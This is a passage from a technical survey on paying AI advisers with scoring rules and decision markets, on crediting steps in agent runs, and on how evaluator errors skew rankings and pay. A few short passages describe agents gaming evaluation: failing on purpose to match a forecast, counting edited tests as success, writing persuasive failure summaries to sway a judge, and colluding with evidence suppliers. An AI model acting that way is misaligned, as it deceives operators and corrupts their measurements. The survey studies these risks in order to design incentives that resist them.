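Suppose the baseline is 0.49, the bug-fixing agent's chance of success when it chooses its own first action. With a 10% share, the adviser's average score is a tenth of the recommended action's advantage: +0.021 for reproducing the bug, −0.009 for patching and −0.039 for rewriting. The adviser can't change the baseline, so subtracting it doesn't affect which recommendation scores highest on average.

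With a fixed baseline, the adviser can earn the right total but for the wrong tasks. Suppose half the tasks are easy, and the agent's default action succeeds 90% of the time. On the other half it succeeds 10% of the time, but the adviser knows an action that succeeds 40% of the time. The last two columns show the average payment for a full share.

| Task | Success without advice | Success with advice | Fixed baseline of 0.5 | Baseline from a re-run without advice |
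|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.9 | 0.9 | +0.4 | 0 |
| Hard | 0.1 | 0.4 | −0.1 | +0.3 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.65 | +0.15 | +0.15 |

Both baselines give the adviser an average score of 0.15, which is its true marginal impact. But the fixed baseline rewards it for easy tasks, where it changes nothing, and penalizes it for hard tasks, where it helps, so an adviser that can turn down work would turn down the hard tasks.

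Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that, in their setting, the operator can't pay an adviser in proportion to how much its report changes the operator's beliefs. The operator must pay the same for two pieces of evidence that imply the same expected value for the recommended action, even if one reverses the decision and the other changes nothing. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest setting the adviser's share or fee in advance, based on how much the operator would pay for access to the adviser's information.

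Their setting excludes payments based on what another action would have led to. Re-running the task without advice provides that information. The result of the re-run doesn't depend on the adviser's report, so subtracting it from the payment leaves the adviser's incentives unchanged and pays the adviser for the advice's effect on each task. Subtracting it also makes the payment noisier. If the chance of success is 0.7 with advice and 0.49 without it, the payment for a full share has a standard deviation of 0.68 with one re-run subtracted, compared with 0.46 with a fixed baseline.

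### Choosing at random

Chen and Kash's alternative lets the operator collect honest forecasts for every action. The operator gives each action some chance of being taken, draws one at random, and divides the adviser's score by that action's probability, which is inverse-probability weighting. If the operator takes an action that had a 5% chance, the score is multiplied by 20. On average, the adviser's score is the same as if the operator had tested every forecast, so the adviser no longer gains by steering the operator towards a predictable action.

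The drawback is that the operator must sometimes take an action it expects to be worse. Suppose the agent usually reproduces the bug, which succeeds 70% of the time, but sometimes patches it, which succeeds 40% of the time.

| Chance of patching | Average loss per decision | Multiplier when the agent patches | Standard deviation of the adviser's score from patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.06 | 5 | 0.53 |
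| 5% | 0.015 | 20 | 1.13 |
| 1% | 0.003 | 100 | 2.58 |

With a 5% chance of patching, the operator loses an average of 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.015 fixed bugs per decision. Patching less often reduces this loss but makes the adviser's score much more variable. At 1%, an adviser who honestly forecasts 0.4 loses 36 points if the patch works and 16 if it fails, but the forecast goes unscored in most decisions because the operator doesn't patch.

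Chen, Kash and colleagues show that an adviser has a strict incentive to be honest about every action only if every action has some chance of being taken. The operator therefore can't always follow the best advice it gets, and must carry out whichever action it draws, even an unlikely one. If it draws patching but reproduces the bug instead, the forecast for patching goes untested and the adviser can again misreport it without risk. The operator can't use this method for actions that are too dangerous to try, such as deleting a production database, and has to remove them from the list.

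*Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) adapts the method to markets where participants trade. A security for one action and outcome pays $1 divided by the action's probability if both occur. If the agent has a 5% chance of patching, a security on patching succeeding pays $20 if the agent patches and succeeds. If patching is forecast to succeed 40% of the time, the security is worth 0.05 × 0.4 × $20 = $0.40. Traders can't lose more than they paid, whereas a forecaster paid by the scaled score may owe money afterwards. Both versions pay the same on average, but individual payments can differ.

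The scaled scores can also serve as rewards in training. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) uses them for a group of agents that each report forecasts before the operator draws an action. Rare actions then produce very large rewards, which make training noisier.

### Adding a small reward for the forecast

Boeken and colleagues found a way to get a full honest forecast for the chosen action without random choices. The operator takes the action with the highest expected value according to the forecasts, then pays

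value of the outcome + Δ × proper score of the forecast

The value and the score both range from 0 to 1. The operator must know that any two actions differ in expected value by more than Δ. A better forecast score can add at most Δ, so it cannot make up for recommending a worse action. Once the adviser has recommended the best action, a strictly proper score gives it a reason to forecast the whole distribution honestly.

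This does not contradict Oesterheld and Conitzer's theorem, because the assumptions differ. Their theorem requires a rule to work whatever the adviser believes, including when two actions are almost equally good. Its proof depends on making one action very slightly better than another, which the assumed gap rules out.

Suppose Δ is 0.2 and the scheme uses the multi-outcome Brier score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The safe action always leaves the bug half fixed and earns 0.50 + 0.20 = 0.70. The risky action fixes the bug completely 52% of the time and otherwise leaves it unfixed. It has a higher expected value but earns only 0.52 + 0.15 = 0.67, because its result is harder to predict. The adviser recommends the wrong action because the 0.02 gap in expected value is smaller than Δ.

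The damage is limited, since the forecast score can never lead the adviser to give up more than Δ of the outcome's value. With Δ at 0.01, it would recommend the risky action. But a Δ this small also weakens the incentive to forecast accurately. Forecasting a 62% chance of a complete fix instead of 52% would lower the adviser's score by only 0.0001 on average. The scheme suits decisions where the options clearly differ in value, and Boeken and colleagues mention risky medical operations and bold marketing campaigns as possible cases.

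They also propose a score that removes the advantage of predictable actions directly. The average squared error of a forecast f is (f − q)² + q(1 − q), where q is the true chance of success. Only the first part is the adviser's fault. If the operator tries the chosen action n times and a fraction p̂ of the attempts succeed, an unbiased estimate of that part is

(p̂ − f)² − p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1)

Under this penalty, an honest forecast loses nothing on average, whatever the action. The adviser therefore has no reason to prefer a predictable action, but also no reason to recommend the best one. An operator that can repeat the chosen action could give the adviser a share of the average outcome, minus the penalty. The adviser would then do best by recommending the best action and forecasting its outcome honestly, and this holds without any assumed gap. It works because the operator sees several outcomes,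 whereas Oesterheld and Conitzer's operator sees only one.

### Forecasting something else, or against someone else

In *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, Wang and Pfeiffer (2023) have advisers forecast what the operator's own piece of evidence about one of the actions shows. A proper scoring rule sets the advisers' payments by comparing their forecasts with that evidence. Since the payments don't depend on which action the operator takes, the operator can always take the best one.

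For example, the operator could run a hidden test on one of two candidate patches, without revealing which, and ask advisers to forecast whether each would pass. Suppose a good patch passes two times in three and a bad one passes one time in three. An adviser that thinks a patch has a 2/3 chance of being good should forecast a pass with probability 2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 5/9. The operator can work backwards from 5/9 to 2/3, combine this estimate with the test result and choose a patch.

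The advisers must not be able to see or influence the hidden test, and the operator needs to know how well it predicts the real outcome. If the test ignores speed, for example, advisers have no reason to report that a patch is slow. If the operator has no evidence of its own, Wang and Pfeiffer suggest giving one agent a share in the project in return for its evidence. The other agents then forecast what that evidence will be. The operator can also collect evidence from two agents and reward them when they agree, with a penalty if they tend to agree regardless of the task. Both methods fail if the agents who supply the evidence collude with the forecasters.

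In their simulation, three learning agents forecast the operator's evidence about two actions. After about 5 million steps, the operator's decisions were as good as those of a statistical model that had everyone's evidence. The evidence consisted of single yes-or-no signals with fixed error rates, so the result is only weak evidence about written advice from language models.

Making advisers compete is another way to avoid choosing actions at random. In one scheme from *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), two advisers forecast the outcome of every action, and the operator takes the action with the best average forecast. Each adviser receives its own score minus the other's. A predictable action raises both scores equally, so neither adviser gains by steering the operator towards it. This requires the advisers to have the same information, because one that knows more than its rival about an action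 can gain by getting the operator to choose it.

### Using an AI agent as the adviser

The right scheme depends on what the operator wants to learn and what it can measure or control.

| Scheme | What the adviser has a reason to reveal | What the operator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed share | The best action | A sound measure of the outcome |
| Shares at a rising price | The best action and its expected value | The same, with a suitable price schedule |
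| Random choice with scaled scores | Forecasts for every action | Willingness to take every listed action, and a record of the probabilities |
| Share plus a small forecast score | The best action and a full forecast for it | A known minimum gap between actions |
| Proxy forecasting | Forecasts of the operator's evidence | Independent evidence that the advisers can't see or influence |
| Competing advisers | Forecasts for the chosen action | Two advisers with the same information |

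AI agents often carry out the action they recommend, which creates another problem for forecast scores. An agent that forecasts certain failure and then fails on purpose gets a perfect Brier score. Chen, Kash and colleagues cite earlier work on scoring rules for forecasters who can influence the outcome. These rules reward interference only when it is helpful. Giving the agent a share has a similar effect, because its reward is larger when the task succeeds. But a share also gives the agent an incentive to exploit flaws in the outcome measure, such as counting edited tests as a success.

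An adviser may also benefit from the decision in other ways. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, gives the example of a weather forecaster whose relative owns a banquet hall. A forecast of rain would make the mayor move an outdoor ceremony to the hall. If the mayor knows how much the forecaster gains from the move, she can adjust the payment to cancel the gain. If she knows it only roughly, she can limit the incentive to misreport but not remove it. Boutilier assumes that the weather is the same whichever venue the mayor picks, so she can always check the forecast.

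When the action affects the outcome, the adviser's share has to be large enough to outweigh its outside interest. Suppose an AI adviser's owner also sells a tool that the adviser could recommend, and values a sale at 0.02 of a fixed bug. If using the tool lowers the chance of success by 0.3, then with a 5% share the owner loses only 0.015 by recommending it, which is less than the 0.02 gained from the sale. The owner does better with honest advice only if the share is above 6.7%.

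## Testing whether the scores find the actions that mattered

Nobody can see an action's true marginal impact in a real run, so a wrong score can look just like a right one. To help tell them apart, an evaluator can plant a known cause, repeat the measurement, compare the scores with independent re-runs, use the scores to make a decision, or train an agent on them. Scores that pass the earlier checks can still fail the later ones.

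### Planted causes and repeated measurements

An evaluator can plant a cause of failure by taking a successful bug-fixing run, changing the correct file name in one message to a wrong one, and letting the run continue. The agent may notice the mistake and recover, so the evaluator has to re-run both versions to confirm that the mistake lowers the chance of success. If it does, a sound method should give that message a low score. Shah used the same principle to test Causal Agent Replay on small artificial systems. A method that fails such a check has a flaw in its calculations or assumptions, but one that passes may still fail on natural mistakes, because planted mistakes tend to be obvious and isolated, while a real run may fail through several small errors.

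Another test is to plant an action that can't affect the outcome, such as printing the date. A method that scores it highly will probably give credit to idle steps in real runs too.

Repeating a measurement shows how much of a score is noise. In C3's ten-agent chain, for example, splitting the re-runs into two halves gave almost unrelated rankings of the first agent's messages. But repetition can't reveal an error that both measurements share, such as a judge's tendency to overrate patching.

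### Comparing scores with independent re-runs

Heady Zhang's *Credit Without Ground Truth* (2026) checked scores against re-runs of a 7-billion-parameter agent in ALFWorld, the simulated household. (The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* is by a different Zhang.) At each of 172 turns, Zhang collected two separate sets of re-runs. Each set had 16 continuations of the original action and 16 of each of four alternatives, for a total of 27,520 continuations across all turns.

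The two sets agreed fairly well on the size of the effects but poorly on their order. The Pearson correlation, which compares the values themselves, was 0.736, and the average difference was 0.056. The rank correlation across all turns was only 0.330.

Both figures can be right if most actions have almost no effect. Suppose 10 of 100 actions raise the chance of success by 0.5, the other 90 do nothing, and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. Two sets of measurements then have a Pearson correlation of about 0.69, because the ten large effects appear in both. Their rank correlation is only about 0.27, because random error determines the order of the other 90 actions. Re-runs like these can identify a few decisive actions but can't rank every action.

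Zhang also compared the effects measured in re-runs with scores from a language-model judge and from hindsight credit in the style of HCAPO. These comparisons used an earlier set of re-runs, which covered more turns but often had only three continuations per action. Zhang calculated the rank correlation between the scores and the measured effects within each run, then took the median across runs. The median was 0.114 for the judge (95% confidence interval 0.027 to 0.168) and 0.019 for hindsight credit (−0.109 to 0.081), so the correlation for hindsight credit could be positive or negative.

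The re-runs may explain part of this weak alignment. At 1,184 of 1,768 turns, every continuation failed, whichever action the agent took. But an action that succeeds 63% of the time has a 5% chance of failing three times in a row, so the re-runs could have missed large effects at these turns. Noise in the reference lowers its agreement with any score, even a perfect one.

The first version of the audit concluded that no signal identified the important steps better than chance. It counted a method as better than chance only if the method's confidence interval did not overlap the interval for the same scores in shuffled order. The judge's interval excludes zero but overlaps the shuffled one, which runs from −0.049 to 0.117. This test is strict because two intervals can overlap even when the difference between the estimates is real. The revision replaces the original conclusion with a milder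 one, which treats the judge's alignment as a modest positive finding and leaves open whether hindsight credit adds anything.

The first version also found a median rank correlation of 0.75 between hindsight credit and the probability the model assigned to each action. Such a correlation is likely under HCAPO's formula, which can rate a routine step above a useful one.

### Comparing scores with people's labels

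Re-running takes a lot of computation, so many researchers use human labels instead. The best-known benchmark with such labels is Who&When (2025), a set of failed runs by teams of language-model agents. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the mistake step as the earliest step whose error causes the failure. Step accuracy is how often a method picks that exact step. Agent accuracy is how often it picks a step by the right agent, which is easier because one agent may act many times.

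The best step accuracy on Who&When in the original 2025 study was about 14%. Shah, in June 2026, and *CausalFlow*, which gives 14.2%, both quote that study rather than measuring accuracy again. Newer methods reportedly do better. *StepFinder* (Zhu, 2026) reports higher step accuracy than methods based on language models, with 79% less computing time than the fastest of them. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) claims the best step accuracy on both parts of the benchmark, but step accuracy was still well below agent accuracy for every method it tested.

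In October 2026, *BLADE* (2026) reported an average step accuracy of 57.6% across five other sets of natural and planted failures, compared with 52.0% for the best existing method. This shows that 14% is not a general limit on automated methods, but because the sets differ in difficulty, it doesn't show that accuracy on Who&When has risen to 57.6%. Small differences between methods may also be due to chance. On the 184 labelled failures used in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026), for example, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of 3.7 percentage points.

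Even perfect agreement with the labels wouldn't show that a method measures marginal impact. Suppose a searcher picks a wrong document half the time, and a checker catches nine in ten of these errors. The team succeeds whenever the searcher is right or the checker catches the error, so its chance of success is 0.95. If the searcher picks a wrong document and the checker misses it, the label goes to the searcher because its error came first. But the wrong document lowered the chance of success only from 0.95 to 0.90, an advantage of −0.05, while the checker's miss lowered it from 0.90 to 0, an advantage of −0.90.

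### What judges of coding agents measure

He, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures*, examined 499 runs in which an agent had to find the files relevant to a software problem. To measure the effects of individual steps, they re-ran the agent eight times from each of 190 points in 38 of the tasks. The outcome was the share of the correct files that the agent found.

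Only 5.3% of the estimated effects passed the usual 5% significance test, about as many as chance would produce, and none remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Eight continuations are too few to detect most effects. If each run is scored 0 or 1 and has a 50% chance of success, the difference between two averages of eight runs has a standard deviation of 0.25. The researchers therefore present their result as a limit on what can be measured at a reasonable cost, not as evidence that individual steps don't matter.

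The spread in the re-runs' outcomes depended mainly on the task. After the researchers adjusted for the average outcome, differences between tasks explained 64% of the variation in spread, compared with about 20% in shuffled data. The type of tool used at a step had no detectable effect.

Their clearest result comes from giving a language-model judge the same instructions twice, once with the steps after the scored step hidden and once with them visible. When the judge could see the later steps, it chose a later step in 59 of 70 runs and the same step in ten. The average shift was 54% of the run's length, or about 11 steps in a 20-step run. Two other judges showed a similar shift in a smaller test on 23 runs. The runs were the same in both conditions, so the result doesn't depend on knowing which step mattered.

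When the judge had the whole trace, 90% of the steps it chose used or revealed a correct file, compared with 41% of all steps. The judge was therefore good at finding steps related to the answer. Such a step may still have made little difference, for example if the agent would have found the same file a moment later anyway.

### Using the scores to make a decision

Scores can be useful even when they rank most actions badly. If an operator can change only one action in a failed run, the scores need only identify a good place to intervene. The operator should then compare the result with that of the same intervention at an action chosen without the scores.

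In Zhang's audit, the measured benefit of using credit scores depended on the comparison. Zhang took 30 failed runs, used the scores to choose a position in each, changed the action there and continued the run. This succeeded 8.54 percentage points more often than repeating the original action at the same position, but only 3.33 points more often than changing the action at a random position. The 3.33-point difference is one extra success in 30 runs, so the audit doesn't settle whether the scores choose better positions than chance.

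About 5 of the 8.54 points therefore came from trying a different action at all. The full gain is relevant to deciding whether to use the whole procedure, but only the remaining 3.33 points are relevant to deciding whether to use the scores, and those points could reflect a real benefit or chance.

*CausalFlow* evaluates its scores by repairing failures. It asks a language model for three corrected versions of a step, and counts the step as responsible if at least one of them makes the run succeed. It repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs, or 42.7%. But on three of the four sets of tasks, a model predicted whether the corrected run would succeed. On the fourth, a set of Python programming tasks, the evaluators executed the corrected code.

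On those programming tasks, *CausalFlow* repaired 41.2% of failures. Self-Refine, which has the model revise its own answer without first locating the faulty step, repaired 80.3%. *CausalFlow* made smaller edits, which may be easier for a developer to review, but its scores weren't necessary for most repairs.

A successful repair also doesn't prove that the replaced step was at fault. The model writing the correction is told that the run failed and can add missing information. If a bug-fixing run fails because the final patch is wrong, a replacement for the first message could describe the right patch. The run would then succeed, and the method would label the first message as the faulty step, even though it contained no error.

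### Does better credit improve training?

Some training results are encouraging. C3, TWICE and the method of Li, Wang and colleagues each beat training with one shared score per run on at least one set of tasks.

Such gains can have causes other than finding the right actions. A scoring method may also change the number of runs, the size of each update or the number of examples used in training. *TRACE* (2026), which scores the turns of search agents and is unrelated to TRACER, holds some of these constant by giving every method in its controlled comparison the same tools, training data and final reward. A gain could still come from giving turns different amounts of credit, regardless of which turns get more. Assigning the same scores to randomly chosen turns would help to test this.

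The first version of Zhang's audit included a training experiment that illustrates the problem. Methods that credited fewer steps kept fewer examples and so made fewer updates. This fully explained the apparent differences between the methods. None of the seven training conditions reliably beat the untrained model. The revised version calls these results inconclusive.

The revision adds a short trial with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. One version received hindsight credit from a prompt that included the result of the run, and the other from a prompt that left it out. The version with the result was 1.56 percentage points ahead after three updates and 1.56 points behind after six, a difference of two of the 128 test tasks each time. The trial was also a weak test, because only 7 of the 96 groups of attempts in the hindsight condition contained both successes and failures, and GRPO could learn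 nothing from the outcomes in the other groups.

### When credit should be spread out

Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage, Not Targeting*, tested directly whether crediting particular turns helps. Their main experiment used simulated customer-service tasks in which an agent must look up and change records in a shop's database. They used each method to train the same 14-billion-parameter model on the same recorded runs, for a single update. The test score is the average share of required changes that the agent made correctly.

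| Training credit | Test score |
|---|---|
| No training | 0.522 |
| Success or failure only | 0.484 |
| Share of correct changes, credited to every turn | 0.563 |
| Same score, concentrated on turns that made progress | 0.510 |
| Same score, concentrated on random turns | 0.513 |

Crediting the turns that made progress did no better than crediting random ones, and both did worse than crediting every turn. In 98% of the runs, all the measurable progress came in one turn, when the agent changed the database. Success usually took five to eight tool calls, including lookups of the customer and the order. The lookups got no credit because they didn't change the database, although the agent couldn't have made the final change without them.

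Measurable progress in this sense differs from marginal impact, because a lookup can greatly raise the chance of success without changing the database. A good estimate of marginal impact would give the lookup credit. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against one common way of locating important turns than against accurate scores. It also doesn't rule out a moderate benefit from choosing the right turns, since the 95% confidence interval for the difference between random and progress-based credit ran from −0.07 to +0.10.

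Crediting every turn also gave each run more credit in total in the main experiment. In a test with another model on a different set of tool-use tasks, Zhou and colleagues kept the total fixed and varied how many turns shared it.

| Turns that share the credit | Success rate compared with sharing it among all turns |
|---|---|
| One | −0.048 |
| About three, at steps the automatic checker can see | −0.017 |
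| About three, chosen at random | −0.003 |
| Every tool call, about five or six | +0.010 |

Only the loss from using a single turn is clearly different from zero. These results therefore show that extreme concentration is harmful, but not that moderate concentration is.

The differences are small enough that ordinary variation can hide them. When Zhou and colleagues retested four of their trained models, the scores changed by between −0.042 and +0.159. They therefore tested competing methods together on the same tasks and compared them within each batch. If a study tests its models in separate batches, this variation could look like a benefit from better credit assignment.

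In a small artificial task, concentrated credit won only when the checker could verify about 80% of the necessary steps separately. In the two real sets of tasks, it could verify roughly 15% and 40%. But concentrated credit still didn't win when extra labels revealed more steps to a real model, so the 80% threshold may not apply outside the artificial task.

### When it pays to find the decisive turns

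*Drowning in Routine* (Pernot and Retault, 2026) analyzes runs in which only a few turns affect the result. The share of such turns is the decision density, ρ. When all turns in a run share one score, each routine turn pushes the model in a direction that averages to zero over many runs but adds noise in each one. Adding routine turns to a run leaves the useful signal unchanged, while the variance of the noise grows in proportion to the run's length. Perfect scores for individual turns would be zero at every routine turn and add no such noise.

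The advantage of turn-level scores, measured as the ratio of signal to noise, is therefore proportional to 1/√ρ. If the scores have random errors, it becomes proportional to

1/√(ρ + σ²)

where σ² measures the noise that the errors add to training. Suppose 2% of turns are decisive. The formula gives 7.1 for perfect scores, 5.0 if σ² is 0.02, and 1.4 if σ² is 0.5. Noisy scores thus lose most of their advantage in exactly the runs where good ones would help most. The formula also assumes that errors average out. Biased scores can push training in the wrong direction, however few turns are decisive.

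Pernot and Retault tested the theory in an artificial environment where they could set the decision density exactly. With one decisive turn in 51, turn-level scores had 17.4 times the signal-to-noise ratio of a shared score, compared with 2.3 times when every turn was decisive. The effect on training was much smaller. Training with the shared score took about 2.1 times as many steps with one decisive turn in 51, and about the same number when every turn was decisive. These counts exclude the extra runs that the turn-level method used to estimate its scores. The experiments used a small model trained from scratch and did not include language-model agents.

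The two studies are compatible because a necessary turn isn't always decisive. A necessary lookup has an advantage of zero if the agent always makes it, but it becomes decisive if the agent sometimes skips it. In Zhou and colleagues' main experiment, the agent completed the necessary chain of steps in only about 70% of runs, so there was still reason to reinforce several of those steps in training.

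In the first version of Zhang's audit, about 30% of the measured ALFWorld turns showed some effect on the outcome. This is a rough estimate of the decision density ρ, because with so few continuations the count includes some chance differences and misses some real effects. At that density, 1/√ρ is about 1.8, so even perfect scores would have much less of an advantage than in runs where 2% of turns are decisive.

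## How evaluator errors change the division of credit and money

An evaluator's error changes an agent's score, which a rule then turns into payment, further work or training signal. Depending on the rule, a large error may barely change how money is divided, or a small one may leave an agent with nothing.

### Errors that shrink a gap and errors that reverse it

Suppose a judge passes 90% of successful runs and 20% of failed ones. An agent whose true chance of success is p then gets an average score of

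0.9p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.7p

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, derive a general formula in which an agent's average score rises linearly with its true success rate, with a slope of 1 minus the two error rates. If the evaluator passes 20% of failures and rejects 10% of successes, an agent that succeeds 60% of the time scores 0.62, and one that succeeds 30% of the time scores 0.41. The better agent still scores higher, but the gap shrinks from 0.30 to 0.21, so the operator needs slightly more than twice as many runs to be equally sure of the ranking.

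Evaluator errors can make payments wrong even when the ranking is right. If the two agents split £100 in proportion to their scores, the better one gets £60.20 instead of £66.70. An agent that never succeeds would score 0.2, so it would also earn money. Subtracting a baseline scored by the same judge removes the 0.2, but the judge still understates differences in the chance of success, so an action that raises that chance by 0.21 scores only +0.15.

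Suppose one agent writes persuasive summaries of its failed runs, and the judge passes 40% of those runs instead of 20%. If this agent succeeds half the time, it scores 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.65, which is higher than the 0.62 of the agent that succeeds 60% of the time. More runs would not correct this ranking, but they would make it look more certain.

The judge's overall accuracy doesn't reveal the problem. The judge is right 80.5% of the time on equal numbers of runs by these two agents. A judge that passed 70% of each agent's successes and 30% of each agent's failures would be right only 70% of the time but would rank the two agents correctly.

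Uneven errors are common. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of evaluators used to train language models. Programs that compare an answer with a reference rarely accept wrong answers, but they often reject correct ones because of their format. In an audit by Xin, four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that were mathematically identical to the reference. Two equally good agents could earn different amounts because one writes 1/2 and the other writes 0.5. Language-model judges more often err by accepting wrong answers. One judge in the survey passed 33.6% of wrong answers on MATH-500 and failed 16.2% of correct ones.

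### When the evaluator misjudges one group

Shapley values combine the results of many groups, so an error about one group changes everyone's share. In the earlier team of a searcher, a solver and a checker, suppose the evaluator estimates the full team's success at 0.9 instead of 0.8. Each member joins last in a third of the possible orders, so the extra 0.1 adds 0.033 to each Shapley value. This raises the checker's value by 67% but the solver's by only 6%.

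If the client divides a fixed payment in proportion to Shapley values, the shares change as follows. The last column shows a different error, in which the evaluator rates the solver-checker pair at 0.6 instead of 0.5.

| Member | Correct share | Full team overrated | Solver and checker overrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searcher | 18.8% | 20.4% | 14.6% |
| Solver | 75.0% | 70.4% | 77.1% |
| Checker | 6.3% | 9.3% | 8.3% |

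Out of £1,000, the solver loses about £46 when the evaluator overrates the full team, even though the solver's Shapley value goes up. When the evaluator overrates the pair, the searcher loses about £42 because the team looks better without a searcher than it was. The searcher took no part in the misjudged runs.

Leave-one-out values are more sensitive to an error in the full team's estimated result, because each one is calculated from that result. The 0.1 error doubles the checker's leave-one-out value, from 0.1 to 0.2. Changing the evaluator also mattered much more than changing the credit rule in CASI's comparison of rules for search queries.

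### Choosing the top scorer

The agent with the highest score may have come top partly through luck, so its score tends to exaggerate how good it is. The same problem arises when choosing the best of several alternatives using noisy estimates.

Suppose ten agents' true values have a standard deviation of 0.1, and each score has a noise variance of 0.083, the figure for a C3 score with four alternatives and four continuations each. If the true values and the noise are normally distributed, the highest of the ten scores is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The scores have a variance of 0.01 + 0.083 = 0.093, or a standard deviation of 0.306, so the top scorer appears 0.47 better than average.

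Its true value is likely to be much closer to the average. Let t be an agent's true difference from the average, and s = t + e its measured difference, where e is noise. The variance of t is τ² and that of e is σ². To predict t, multiply s by a number b chosen to minimize the average squared error:

E[(t − bs)²] = (1 − b)²τ² + b²σ²

The derivative with respect to b is zero when

b = τ²/(τ² + σ²)

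Here b = 0.01/0.093 = 0.107, so the top scorer's expected advantage is 0.107 × 0.47 = 0.05. Multiplying scores by b is called shrinkage. The best of the ten agents has a true advantage of about 0.15 over the average, so choosing the top scorer achieves about a third of the possible gain. Ten times as many runs would cut the noise variance to a tenth. The top score would then be 0.21 above average, and the top scorer's expected advantage would be 0.11.

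Testing more agents without testing each one more thoroughly exaggerates the top scorer's lead even more. Among 100 agents, the top scorer appears to be 0.77 above average but is actually 0.08 above. Picking the highest-scoring action from a long run has the same problem, especially when few actions have much effect, as in the ALFWorld audit.

When all scores are equally noisy, shrinkage changes their size but not their order. It can change the order when some agents have had more runs than others, because scores based on fewer runs are noisier and shrink more. Without shrinkage, a list of top scorers favours the agents with the fewest runs. Suppose one agent scores +0.30 with a noise variance of 0.083, and another scores +0.10 with a noise variance of 0.005. Shrinkage reduces the first score to +0.03 and the second to +0.07.

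To apply shrinkage, the operator has to know how much the agents truly differ. The operator can estimate this by subtracting the noise variance from the variance of the scores. With ten agents, that estimate has a standard error of 0.044, more than four times the true variance of 0.01. Reducing the standard error to 0.005 would take about 700 scores, so an operator with a small team has to rely on records of similar agents.

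Paying agents by their shrunken scores also weakens their incentive to improve. With b = 0.107, an agent that improves by 0.1 can expect its shrunken score to rise by only 0.011. The shrunken score is still the better estimate of what an agent is worth, so operators can use it to choose agents and pay them by another rule.

### Dividing money near a tie

Suppose two agents succeed 60% and 58% of the time, and the evaluator overrates the second by 0.03. The effect on their pay depends on the allocation rule. Each cell lists the first agent's payment, then the second's.

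| Rule | Correct scores (0.60 and 0.58) | With the error (0.60 and 0.61) |
|---|---|---|
| £100 in proportion to the scores | £50.85 and £49.15 | £49.59 and £50.41 |
| £50 for each score of at least 0.59 | £50 and £0 | £50 and £50 |
| £100 to the highest score | £100 and £0 | £0 and £100 |

The error moves £1.26 under the proportional rule and the whole £100 under winner-take-all. The threshold rule is just as abrupt for an agent near the threshold, but small errors have no effect on agents further from it. If the threshold were 0.40, an error of 0.03 would change nothing.

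Random noise has the same effect. If each score is the average of 100 runs, the worse agent scores higher in about 39% of rounds, and winner-take-all then gives it the whole £100. Under proportional division, the first agent's share varies by only about 3 percentage points from round to round.

When two agents are nearly tied, the client loses little by picking the wrong one. Giving all the work to the second agent reduces successes by 0.02 per task, regardless of who gets the money. When the agents clearly differ, dividing the work proportionally is wasteful. If they succeed 90% and 30% of the time, a proportional split sends a quarter of the tasks to the worse agent, and 75% of all tasks succeed, compared with 90% if the better agent did everything. An operator can assign most of the work to the top scorer and still divide a bonus proportionally.

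Paying agents in proportion to their scores is stable only if the scores are far from zero. Suppose a client pays two agents for their marginal impact, and they add 0.03 and 0.01. The second agent should get 25% of the money, but if the evaluator overrates it by 0.03, its share rises to 57%.

Winner-take-all also makes errors last longer. An agent that loses because of bad luck gets no more runs, so nobody finds out that its score was too low. The winner keeps working, so if its score was too high, the evaluator has many chances to find out.

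Training can also settle on one of several equally correct ways of answering a question. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyses this in a simplified model of GRPO. Even when the evaluator is better than chance, the language model converges to the correct way that was most common at the start, and the other correct ways disappear.

### Accurate forecasts that lead to worse decisions

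An evaluator's average accuracy can improve while the decisions based on it get worse. Suppose the true chances of success are 70% for reproducing the bug and 40% for patching it. One evaluator forecasts 95% and 15%, so it is off by 25 percentage points on both but still correctly ranks reproducing the bug first. Another forecasts 54% and 55%. Its squared error is less than half as large, but it ranks patching first, which lowers the expected number of successes by 0.3 per decision.

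*Calibration Error for Decision Making* (Hu and Wu, 2024) gives an example in which the same forecasting errors harm one person but not another. A forecaster gives a 40% chance of rain on half the days, when it actually rains 20% of the time, and a 60% chance on the other half, when it actually rains 80% of the time. Someone who takes an umbrella whenever the forecast is at least 50% isn't harmed, because correcting the forecasts wouldn't change any decision. Someone whose threshold is 30% wrongly takes an umbrella on the days with a 40% forecast, when the actual chance of rain is only 20%.

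*Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (Raeth and Ludwig, 2025) tested this with real weather forecasts. It compared a conventional model, which simulates the physics of the atmosphere, with ArchesWeatherGen, a machine-learning model. Each produced 50 possible forecasts at a time for 2021, up to 15 days ahead. A simulated farmer used them to decide whether to protect crops from frost. The farmer loses crops if a frost is missed and loses money if the protection is unnecessary. Raeth and Ludwig varied the size of these losses and the temperature at which the plants die.

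At 15 days, the two models had similar scores on the usual accuracy measures. But the machine-learning model led to costs up to 15% lower than the conventional model's for crops that die only in severe cold, and up to 11% higher for crops that are sensitive to mild cold. Two farmers with different crops should therefore choose different models, but they couldn't tell this from the overall scores. The models differed little when used to decide how much wind power to promise. Raeth and Ludwig suggest that this decision depends on the whole range of possible wind speeds, so errors in one part of the range matter less.

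The costs are hypothetical, chosen to represent plausible farmers, and the comparison covers a single year. Each model was also checked against a different weather record, which may account for part of the difference. But whatever the exact percentages are, errors matter most near the point where the decision changes.

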